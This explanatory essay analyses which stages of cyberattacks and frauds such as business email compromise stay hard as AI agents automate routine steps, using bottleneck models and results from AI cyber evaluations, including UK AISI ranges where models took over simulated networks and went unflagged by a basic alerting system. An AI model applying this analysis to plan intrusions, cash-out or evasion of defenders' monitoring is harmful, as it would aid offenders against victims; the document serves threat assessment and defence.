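# Which steps of cyberattacks, fraud and other harmful projects stay hard once AI agents automate the routine ones

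## Harmful projects as chains of steps

A cyberattack, a fraud or a propaganda campaign goes through stages. The offender has to pick a target, prepare, make contact, get past whatever protects the target, and then turn the result into money, information or political effect. Security researchers call this sequence an attack chain. Failure at one stage usually ends the attempt or sends the offender back to an earlier stage.

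Offenders now hand some of these stages to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction. A chatbot drafts an email when a person asks for one, while an agent with a goal can also look up the recipient, send the email and deal with the reply. But agents are better at some stages than at others, and some stages happen partly outside computers, such as when a bank has to release a payment or somebody has to collect a parcel.

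### A phishing fraud from start to finish

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to give up passwords or money. A gang that uses it against companies first finds firms worth robbing and the employees who handle their payments. It then writes messages that those employees might believe. Some recipients follow a link and type their username and password into a page that the gang controls. The gang uses them to open a mailbox, read the correspondence and divert a genuine payment to another account. Last, it has to move the money until it can spend it without being caught.

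Police call this type of fraud business email compromise. Victims reported $3 billion in losses from it to the FBI in 2025, more than from any other type of crime the bureau lists except investment fraud. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, an undated primer on how AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders, breaks a simple phishing attack into much the same steps and describes even that list as partial.

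### The seven stages of the standard chain

The best-known general version of the chain comes from three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the military term "kill chain" and divided a computer intrusion into seven stages:

1. *Reconnaissance*: the attacker researches possible targets and selects some.
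2. *Weaponization*: the attacker packs harmful code into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. *Delivery*: the attacker gets the package to the target, for example by email.
4. *Exploitation*: the harmful code runs, because of a flaw in the software or because a user fell for a trick.
5. *Installation*: the attacker plants a program that keeps a way in open.
6. *Command and control*: the infected machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now work inside the network.
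7. *Actions on objectives*: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as copying data, damaging it or moving on to other machines.

The three analysts were writing about well-funded espionage groups that return to the same victim for years. They argued that a defender can stop such a group's attack by blocking any one stage, because the attack needs every stage to succeed. Attackers also reuse tools and servers, because building everything afresh each time would cost too much. So a defender who has studied one attempt can often catch the next at a stage that hasn't changed. That applies even to an attacker with a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. If the attacker delivers the new exploit from a server that the defender already blocks, the exploit never reaches its target.

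The argument is weaker for fraud. While a spy who wants one ministry's files has to keep trying that ministry, a phishing gang can choose among thousands of companies. If one company blocks the gang, the chain breaks only for that victim, and the gang writes to the next.

The later of the seven stages also fit fraud badly. A gang with a stolen password may not need to install anything, and nearly everything that makes the crime profitable falls into the last stage. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) describes an attempt to fix this. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. In April 2026 it published a companion for fraud, developed with banks and security companies, which has two stages that ATT&CK lacks. "Positioning" covers what the offender does after getting in to prepare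 the theft, such as collecting or altering data. "Monetization", or cash-out, covers turning stolen money, data or access into funds the offender can safely spend.

### Rare skill, bottlenecks and chokepoints

People who call a step in a crime hard may mean that it needs rare skill, so few people can do it. They may mean that it is the bottleneck, the step that currently limits how many attempts offenders make or how many succeed, so that easing it changes the total. Or they may mean that offenders tend to get caught there. A better word for that kind of step is chokepoint, which means a step that many offenders must pass through and where a defender can act. A step can be any one of these without being the others, as the phishing gang's work shows.

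Writing the software behind the fake login page is hard only because it takes programming skill that few people have. A gang can use one copy in any number of campaigns, so it doesn't need new software for each one. The programmer works on a private machine, where no bank or email company is watching.

Finding targets takes more patience than talent, since much of it consists of reading company websites and social media profiles, but it can hold up the whole operation. The Golden Gate Institute points out that good candidates get scarcer as the search goes on, because only some people are identifiable as employees and have posted enough about themselves to make a tailored message plausible. Once a gang has used up those people, being able to write more emails doesn't give it more good targets. Defenders can do little to stop the search, because they rarely notice a stranger reading public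 pages.

Ordering a transfer takes no special ability. If the gang pulls off a handful of thefts a month and has enough accounts to receive the proceeds, ordering transfers faster would not produce one more theft. But the money has to pass through banks, and banks can stop it. The FBI has a team for this purpose, and the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has a chapter on the team's procedure, called the "Financial Fraud Kill Chain". According to the news site Security Point Break (2026), the team handled 3,900 cases in 2025 involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft, and froze $679 million, or 58%. The percentage covers only cases that reached the team, presumably the ones that victims noticed and reported in time.

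For another gang, the transfer could be all of these at once. If the gang has more stolen access than safe accounts to pay into, cash-out is its bottleneck as well as a chokepoint, and it may need a skilled launderer. The labels therefore depend on the gang as well as the step. One member of an expert panel that the Golden Gate Institute consulted said that state espionage groups generally lack the intelligence they need for an operation rather than technical ability, which an opportunistic ransomware group might lack (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). If so, help with the technical stages would change less for the espionage groups than for the ransomware groups.

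Published work often combines these ideas. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), describes a bottleneck as a stage that puts significant hurdles in the attacker's way and so gives the defender more chance to disrupt the attack. This definition includes both difficulty and chokepoints, but the paper measures bottlenecks by cost. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the working days and money that a median Google expert would need to repeat thirteen major attacks without AI. Any stage that needed at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%.

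Those figures are a fair guide to where the budget of an ambitious attack goes, or did before AI. They do not show which stage limits the number of attacks, because an offender may pay for an expensive stage once and reuse it, while a cheap stage may hold up all the others. The thirteen cases were also chosen for their exceptional impact, and they include the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. A phishing gang would divide its spending quite differently.

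AI has also added a possible chokepoint. When an offender uses a model hosted by its developer, the developer can refuse requests or ban the account. It can also limit some abilities to verified users, an arrangement called trusted access. None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

### New offenders, or more from the old ones

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available to them. A chatbot that writes a good message template for a fraudster provides little uplift if the fraudster could have bought the same template for a few dollars.

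Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026), a proposal for common standards in trials of AI, lists several conflicting uses. The UK's AI Safety Institute used the word for help to people with harmful aims, while the research organisation RAND used it for any gain in human performance. OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the improvement of one model version over another. The proposal avoids the term where it can because it presupposes a gain. Access to AI can also leave people's performance unchanged or make it worse.

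Uplift can increase crime by letting new people commit it, which Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift, or by letting existing offenders commit more of it, which they call throughput uplift. A would-be fraudster who cannot write a convincing business letter in English gains a capability from a model that can. An established gang that already has good writers gains throughput, because the same people can write to many more companies.

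It matters whether AI enables new attackers or lets existing ones do more. The Golden Gate Institute warns that AI could put sophisticated attacks within reach of groups with few resources, who may worry less about retaliation than today's attackers do. Extra volume from existing gangs is a more familiar problem, and it partly works against them, because each further message to the same company is another that an employee might report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, recorded in February that specialists in biological and chemical risks still disagreed about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly enables novices.

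One experiment can show both higher throughput and new capability. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study of 40 people, paired by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Everyone spent eight hours on identical copies of a simulated company network, and one member of each pair had an AI coding agent. Those with the agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without, which looks like higher throughput. But 13 of the 20 people with the agent made a finding inside the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without. Some of those 13 probably could not have got that far without the agent in the time.

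### What the public evidence can show

Hardly anyone outside a criminal gang sees all the steps of its projects. Public knowledge of how AI changes these projects comes mostly from uplift studies, technical tests of AI systems, and companies' reports of misuse.

An uplift study, such as the experiment by Yu and colleagues, compares how people perform a task with and without AI, so it can show whether AI made a difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), a study of biology problems that people can work on at a computer, had a fuller design with four groups: novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and AI models on their own. Comparing the assisted novices with the experts shows how far the novices still have to go, and comparing them with the models shows whether they contributed anything. However, the people in such studies are volunteers, and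 the tasks are often stand-ins for the real ones. Bengio and colleagues note that laws and treaties push researchers on biological weapons towards harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones.

Technical tests measure what an AI agent can do under known conditions. In a capture-the-flag test, or CTF, the agent has to solve a self-contained security puzzle by finding a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network, where testers can run a whole multi-stage attack. CTFs are limited because the puzzle is guaranteed to have a solution and finding the text is guaranteed to count as success. In an open-ended intrusion, as Yu and colleagues observe, the person or agent has to decide which directions are worth pursuing and when the evidence is good enough. A CTF also doesn't test whether an attacker can get money out through a bank.

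A threat intelligence report describes misuse that a company or agency has detected, usually without giving the raw data. It is the only one of these sources that shows what real offenders tried to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies, by attack stage, the activity of 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out accounts whose records were not detailed enough to classify, and it covers only what people did with Anthropic's own models. A stage may seldom appear in such data because AI is of little use there, because few of the offenders got that far, or because they did that part by other means.

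In the same data, offenders' technical sophistication correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the risk score that Guru and colleagues assigned, and they conclude that skill is a poor guide to how much help an offender gets from AI. However, Anthropic devised the score itself, and its model Claude graded the offenders' sophistication. Causes are even harder to establish from such reports. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI assistance, better detection or something unrelated.

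Crime statistics count the damage but are less helpful for measuring AI's part in it. Complaints to the FBI in 2025 linked AI to nearly $893 million of losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Business email compromise made up a little over $30 million of that, about 1% of the $3 billion that victims lost to that type of fraud. The true share could be far higher, because an accounts clerk who has paid a false invoice knows how much was lost but has no good way of telling whether a person or a model wrote the email.

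## How automating one step moves the limit to another

Outsiders rarely see a whole criminal project, so it helps to work out beforehand what automating part of one should do. Automation has different effects on how long a project takes, how many a gang can finish in a month, and how likely each is to succeed. Simple arithmetic on an imaginary project, with invented figures throughout, can illustrate these differences.

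### How long one project takes

Suppose a project takes 80 hours of routine work and 20 hours of work that AI cannot speed up. If an AI agent does the routine work ten times as fast, that part takes 8 hours and the whole project takes 28 hours instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agent did the routine work instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

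This is Amdahl's law, from an argument Gene Amdahl made about computers in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When the share is small, even an enormous speed-up of that part makes the whole only slightly faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

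Automation also makes the remaining steps more important. In the imaginary project, their share of the hours rises from a fifth to more than two-thirds. A defender who adds ten hours of work to those steps now lengthens the project by 36%, up from 10% before automation.

However, Amdahl's law applies to a project of fixed size, and people with faster tools often take on more, as another computer scientist, John Gustafson, objected in 1988. Suppose the gang still works 100 hours, but does ten times as much routine work in the 80 routine hours. If the 20 hard hours stay the same however many targets there are, as when writing the reusable software behind a fake login page, the gang now does what would once have taken 820 hours, or 8.2 times as much as before. If every new target requires its own hard hours, the fivefold limit still applies.

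### How many projects get finished

A gang can run several projects at once, so the number it finishes may matter more than the time each one takes. Suppose that in a month it can find 200 targets, contact 50, get into 10 and collect the proceeds from 25. It finishes 10 projects, because it cannot collect from targets it never got into. The table shows what happens when some of these stages get ten times the capacity.

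| What gets ten times the capacity | Find | Contact | Get in | Collect | Finished per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Finding | 2,000 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Getting in | 200 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Getting in and collecting | 200 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 50 |
| Everything except getting in | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 250 | 10 |
| Everything | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 100 |

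A gang that becomes able to get in ten times as often finishes only two and a half times as many projects, because collecting then becomes the limit. If it automates everything except getting in, it finishes no more than before. So we can't tell whether a crime will become more common just from a security company's report that AI now does three of its four stages.

The table treats each stage as if it had its own staff, which is often wrong. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others. For example, an offender with 160 hours a month who spends 8 hours finding each target and 8 hours getting in can do ten projects a month. If AI takes over the search, the same person can do twenty, even though getting in still takes 8 hours. But this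 works only if the person who did the routine work can also do the hard work. If only one specialist in a gang can get in, the colleagues whom AI has freed from searching can't help.

### The chance that every step works

Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. Nine of them work 90% of the time, and the hard one works 50% of the time. Multiplying these chances gives the whole project a 19% chance of success. If AI raises the nine easy steps to 99%, the project's chance rises to 46%, even though the hard step is no easier.

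Raising only the hard step to 99% would help the offender less, giving the project a 38% chance of success, because small failures at many easy steps add up. This is the best reason not to dismiss AI that automates only the routine parts of a crime. Still, improving the easy steps alone cannot raise the project's chance of success above 50%.

The multiplication comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which proposed a formula for production in which a mistake at any of several tasks can spoil the result. The theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer showed that output in such a system rises steeply with skill, and that people who make few mistakes end up working with one another, because careful work is worth more when nobody else is likely to ruin it.

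The same reasoning suggests that help with a single step does most for people who are already competent. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at the hard step from 50% to 60%. For an offender who succeeds 90% of the time at each of the other nine steps, the overall chance of success rises from 19% to 23%. For one who succeeds 99% of the time at each, it rises from 46% to 55%. A beginner with an even chance at each of the ten steps succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and making one step nearly certain raises this only to about twice in 1,000. To turn a beginner into a serious offender, AI has to help with nearly all of the steps.

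All this assumes that a single failure ends the project. If the offender can try again, a step that works half the time will succeed at least once in three independent tries 88% of the time. An attacker can rerun a program that crashed on a private machine as often as necessary, but a rejected bank transfer may alert the bank. Similarly, one expert on the Golden Gate Institute's panel said that failed espionage operations often expose sensitive sources and methods. AI's ability to repeat work with little effort should therefore help least at the chokepoints.

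### Weak links in the economy

Economists have lately used models of this kind to forecast how much AI will speed up growth. They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". In the simplest version given by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, total output *Y* depends on the output of each task, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

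The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so every task is essential. Even if all the other tasks had infinite output, total output could not exceed that of the scarcest task.

The earlier examples are special cases of this formula. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the smallest of the capacities, as in the table. When σ is one half, the formula becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …, which describes a single crew doing every step in turn, as in Amdahl's law. With the table's starting capacities, such a crew would finish about 6 projects a month. Finding targets ten times faster would raise that by only about 3%, while getting in ten times faster would more than double it. Real gangs presumably fall between these cases.

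The economists Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened to American private business if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines doing those tasks kept improving. By their estimate, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, so most of the gain came from automating more tasks rather than from improving the machines that did the old ones. The estimate is preliminary, and it depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated in which years, a method the economists themselves call "heroic". If the pattern holds for attack chains, AI taking over a new step matters more than AI getting better at a step it already does.

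The forecasts are less certain. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up slowly, and to explode only once machines have taken over the last weak links. In their version based on past automation across the private sector, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, the explosion would come around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that these forecasts are far too slow because automation will come sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about weak links explains most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' views. A weak link slows growth only until somebody automates it, and the formula doesn't predict when that will happen.

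The order of the steps matters as well as their number. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence in which AI can run several neighbouring steps without a person in between. If AI can do five steps out of ten and the five are next to each other, a person hands the work over once and takes it back once, but if they alternate with human steps, someone has to hand work over repeatedly. The paper's June 2026 version concludes that the share of steps AI can do may be a misleading guide to its effects. In the model, gains from better AI are also uneven. One improvement might do little, while the next removes the only human step between two automated stretches.

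People who do the steps that machines can't can also earn more when the other steps are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers do calculations at enormous speed, but people still have to decide what to calculate. In a talk on the same subject, Jones used radiologists as an example. Reading scans is only part of their job, so there are more of them now, on higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training them. If crime works the same way, people who can do the steps that AI can't, such as laundering money, should be able to charge more. A rising price for one criminal service would then be a sign that it had become the bottleneck.

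Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because victims, like attackers, depend on chains of essential links. An attacker who damages one of these links, such as part of the financial system, can do far more harm than the link's size would suggest.

### What holds attacks down from outside

The analysis so far leaves out how victims, police and rival offenders respond. In *Attack Chain Analyses*, the Golden Gate Institute asks why offenders who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind in a week don't carry out 2,000. Its answer is that either some step has steeply diminishing returns, which makes it "rate-limiting", or more attacks would provoke a reaction. It calls such reactions "thermostatic" because they grow with the number of attacks.

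Diminishing returns set in when an offender has used up the easy opportunities. Someone building a network of hijacked computers will eventually run out of badly protected ones. A member of the institute's panel described the same pattern in ransomware. When an easy new way of breaking in appears, gangs all use it at once and attacks spike. Within a couple of weeks they have run out of vulnerable organisations, and attacks drop until another method appears. Faster tools would use up the same victims sooner, and would add victims only by reaching organisations that would otherwise have fixed the flaw in time.

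Each attempt may also reveal the offender's methods. An email provider that serves two companies can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the other. Some offenders could easily do more but hold back because they fear retaliation. The Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital. States hold back partly because their own systems are vulnerable, though they might stop worrying about that in a war.

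If attacks increase anyway, companies train their staff and software makers take security more seriously, but this takes time. Defenders have to test a new tool before they rely on it, since a faulty one can shut down the business it is supposed to protect, while attackers can try something and drop it if it fails. The institute therefore expects rapid change to favour attackers, at least until conditions stabilise. It also expects AI that improves the quality of attacks to matter more than AI that increases their quantity, because a gang that sends better emails gives defenders fewer chances to notice than one that sends more emails.

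The Golden Gate Institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks under three conditions. The advance must help with every rate-limiting step, no strong reaction must stand in the way, and defenders must not benefit just as much. The institute adds that a large jump may come once several abilities together cover all the rate-limiting steps.

The table supports this claim, since a gang that expands three of four stages can gain nothing, while one that expands all four gains tenfold. The jump is less abrupt in the ten-step example. Raising the nine easy steps to 99% takes the chance of success from 19% to 46%, raising only the hard one takes it to 38%, and doing both takes it to 90%. In both cases, the last improvement is worth more when the others are already in place. So even if AI takes over one step after another and crime figures hardly move, the next step may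 still matter. This is a prediction from a model, not a record of what attackers have done.

### Steps that never mattered, and steps that offenders skip

Some steps were never bottlenecks. For targeted phishing, the Golden Gate Institute judged that neither setting up servers nor the first break-in was a bottleneck. It judged that the bottlenecks were finding targets, writing the messages and, at later stages, moving between machines and gaining wider permissions inside a network. These are judgements rather than measurements, made when the institute's reference point for AI capabilities was GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the list of bottlenecks has probably changed since then.

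An offender can also choose a different project, which is a harder problem for the models. Moving through a company's network is difficult, but a fraudster can skip that step by tricking one employee into sending money. The institute expected that AI agents could remove the bottlenecks from this shorter kind of phishing, while attacks that spread through a network might need AI as capable as a human expert. So even if a step stays hard for years, it can protect people only from the crimes that require it.

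Jones and Tonetti distinguish between a task and the procedures for doing it. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have done it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. An obstacle to one procedure lasts until somebody finds another, which is also why offenders may move elsewhere after a police operation. An obstacle to the task itself is harder to get round. Every fraudster, for example, needs some way to cash out.

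The throughput table is also flawed because it counts all projects equally. A gang that finds 2,000 targets instead of 200 can still break into only 10, but it may now pick the 10 richest. Losses would then rise while the number of crimes stayed the same, so counting attacks alone would miss this effect of automation.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists are easier to survey about their bottlenecks than criminal gangs, and they also work through a chain of steps, from an idea to a tested result. In *AI in Science*, published in September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as running experiments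 or collecting data, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

The throughput model predicts that a queue will form in front of a slow stage when AI speeds up the stages before it. But 25% of the scientists said that their backlog had shrunk, so this doesn't happen everywhere. A likely reason is that AI speeds up testing in some fields as well. Codreanu said in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that researchers in computational fields can go from idea to result without leaving the computer. A biologist who predicts something about a protein still has to make the protein and test it.

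The evidence has limits. The scientists were reporting on themselves, and Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruiting them through online panels may have brought in too many frequent users of AI. Google, which sells AI, led the study with its subsidiary Google DeepMind and a group at MIT. The study did not assess how good the waiting hypotheses were, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. If most of them are poor, a longer queue is weak evidence that science is missing discoveries.

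The earlier calculation leaves out the time spent checking AI's output. In the survey, 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. In the imaginary 100-hour project, AI saved 72 hours. Spending a quarter of those on checking would add 18 hours, so the project would take 46 hours instead of 28, making it 2.2 times as fast as without AI rather than 3.6 times. Offenders may need to do less checking, at least where mistakes have minor consequences for them. A fraudster loses little if one email in a hundred makes no sense, but an intruder who acts on a wrong answer inside a company's network may set off an alarm.

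## What tests of AI show about the hard stages of a cyberattack

Testers can measure how often an AI agent makes such mistakes and at which stage of an intrusion. Their results go out of date quickly. The best models of late 2026 routinely do things that no model could do in early 2025, so the month of a test matters as much as the score.

### Google DeepMind's attempt to price each stage

In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues, the Google DeepMind group that had experts estimate how demanding past attacks were, proposed scoring AI models by how much they reduce the time, effort and knowledge needed for each stage of an attack. They objected that a company can't tell what to defend from a model's high score on a hacking puzzle. Their method would assess new models against the same set of typical cyberattacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every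 year.

To choose which types of attack to study, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. The records of AI use covered known hacking groups in over 20 countries that had used Google's model, Gemini. The researchers chose seven types: phishing, malware such as ransomware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of abusing flaws in websites, and attacks through zero-days. They looked for types that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion biases the selection towards attacks that AI is expected to make easier.

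The group then looked for the stages of each type of attack that take the most resources. It used the experts' estimates and detailed timelines of real break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Finally, it chose 50 challenges that tested the skills needed at those stages. They came from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

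Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50: both warm-up tasks, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for operational security (avoiding discovery and hiding who is behind an attack), at 40%, followed by 30% for writing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and 6.25% for exploiting flaws. At face value, AI in early 2025 could already help intruders stay hidden, but breaking in remained hard.

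But the ranking is based on very few challenges. The four percentages are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges solved, which add up to 11 of 50 if each challenge belongs to only one group. If those counts are right, solving one more exploitation challenge would have doubled that group's score. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 16% to 68% for operational security and from almost zero to 30% for exploitation. The groups may also have differed in difficulty, and a group with more hard challenges would score lower whichever skill it tested.

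Rodriguez and colleagues suspected another cause. The operational security challenges needed fewer long sequences of exact commands, and Gemini often got commands slightly wrong. It also fell back on generic strategies or repeated small variations of a failed attempt. These weaknesses of one model could have made almost any long task look like a hard stage.

It is also unclear how much a given success rate would save an attacker, because a failed attempt has almost no consequences at some steps but alerts the victim at others. DeepMind's framework could capture this difference, since testers are meant to record time and scalability as well as success, but the 2025 results include only success rates.

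### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI's hacking skills since 2023. It began by putting questions to chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and later built cyber ranges (simulated networks) because models were solving the CTFs. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level CTFs. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

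AISI also measures the length of task that a model can handle. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that AISI had twice underestimated the pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

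By that point, AISI's tasks were too short to show where Mythos Preview would begin to fail. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and the model completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. These durations are partly guesswork, because the institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and on few of the longest ones.

An intruder has to combine many skills, but a puzzle tests only one, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given the three complete runs, the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

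In results that AISI published in May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Slight improvements in reliability at each step can be enough to double the completion rate. If the 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three runs in ten, and about 98% to finish six. This is only a rough guide, because agents can retry and the steps are surely not equally hard.

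AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, not on the industrial equipment. The later version finished 3 of 10 runs. A model's overall score on a range is therefore weak evidence of which stage is hard unless the testers also report where the failed runs ended.

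An agent's progress also depends on how much computing its operator pays for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. AISI had capped its spring runs at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, and expected better results with a higher cap. So some of the failures probably came from the cap rather than from a stage the agent couldn't complete.

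### What the spring tests left out

In both ranges, AISI explains, the agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee, steal a password or find a machine that faces the internet. For many offenders, breaking in is a substantial part of the work.

Some testers do include the first entry into a network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models by seven stages of attack, including this one, and reports that a leading model completed all seven on a real network without help. Booz Allen has an interest in this finding, because it is an American defence contractor with a cyber security business and the report urges the United States to speed up automated attack and defence. But the report is right that the danger comes from the whole system of model, software tools and freedom to act. A test of the model alone will tend to understate what an attacker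 could do with it.

The spring ranges also had no defenders monitoring the network and none of the usual defensive software, and AISI didn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. An agent could therefore keep trying whenever something failed. In a company with a competent security team, a failed attempt that set off an alarm might get an account blocked and end the attack. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

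There is a little evidence from agents working with detection systems switched on. In another exercise, AISI had agents search for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, which had the same detection and defences as the live version. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. This result from one system is weak evidence of how well agents avoid detection, particularly since the exercise was meant to find flaws for AISI to fix, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on its most basic alerting system to detect an agent.

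### The Zero Energy range

In the autumn AISI tested models on its hardest range so far, a much better protected network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described the results. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges had planted weaknesses that led from one step to the next. Zero Energy had no such planted route and had stronger security controls.

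*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still took over the network in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

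The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before, and it makes the result harder to attribute to memorised methods. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

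The absence of a security team is the bigger gap. Zero Energy is good evidence that current agents can get past a respectable set of controls, such as restricted permissions. Unlike those controls, a security team can respond to an intruder partway through an attack. If an attack takes 15 hours, the team has 15 hours to notice it. But the median attack became almost two-thirds shorter between one OpenAI model and the next, and a team that checks its alerts each morning might already be too late for some attacks.

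Open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which AISI published in December, reports results on three other new ranges, all with stronger security than the early ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. In July AISI put the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones at four to seven months, and the new results suggest that it hasn't changed much. If the gap holds, an open-weight model might match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027, and no company could restore that model's safeguards if users removed them.

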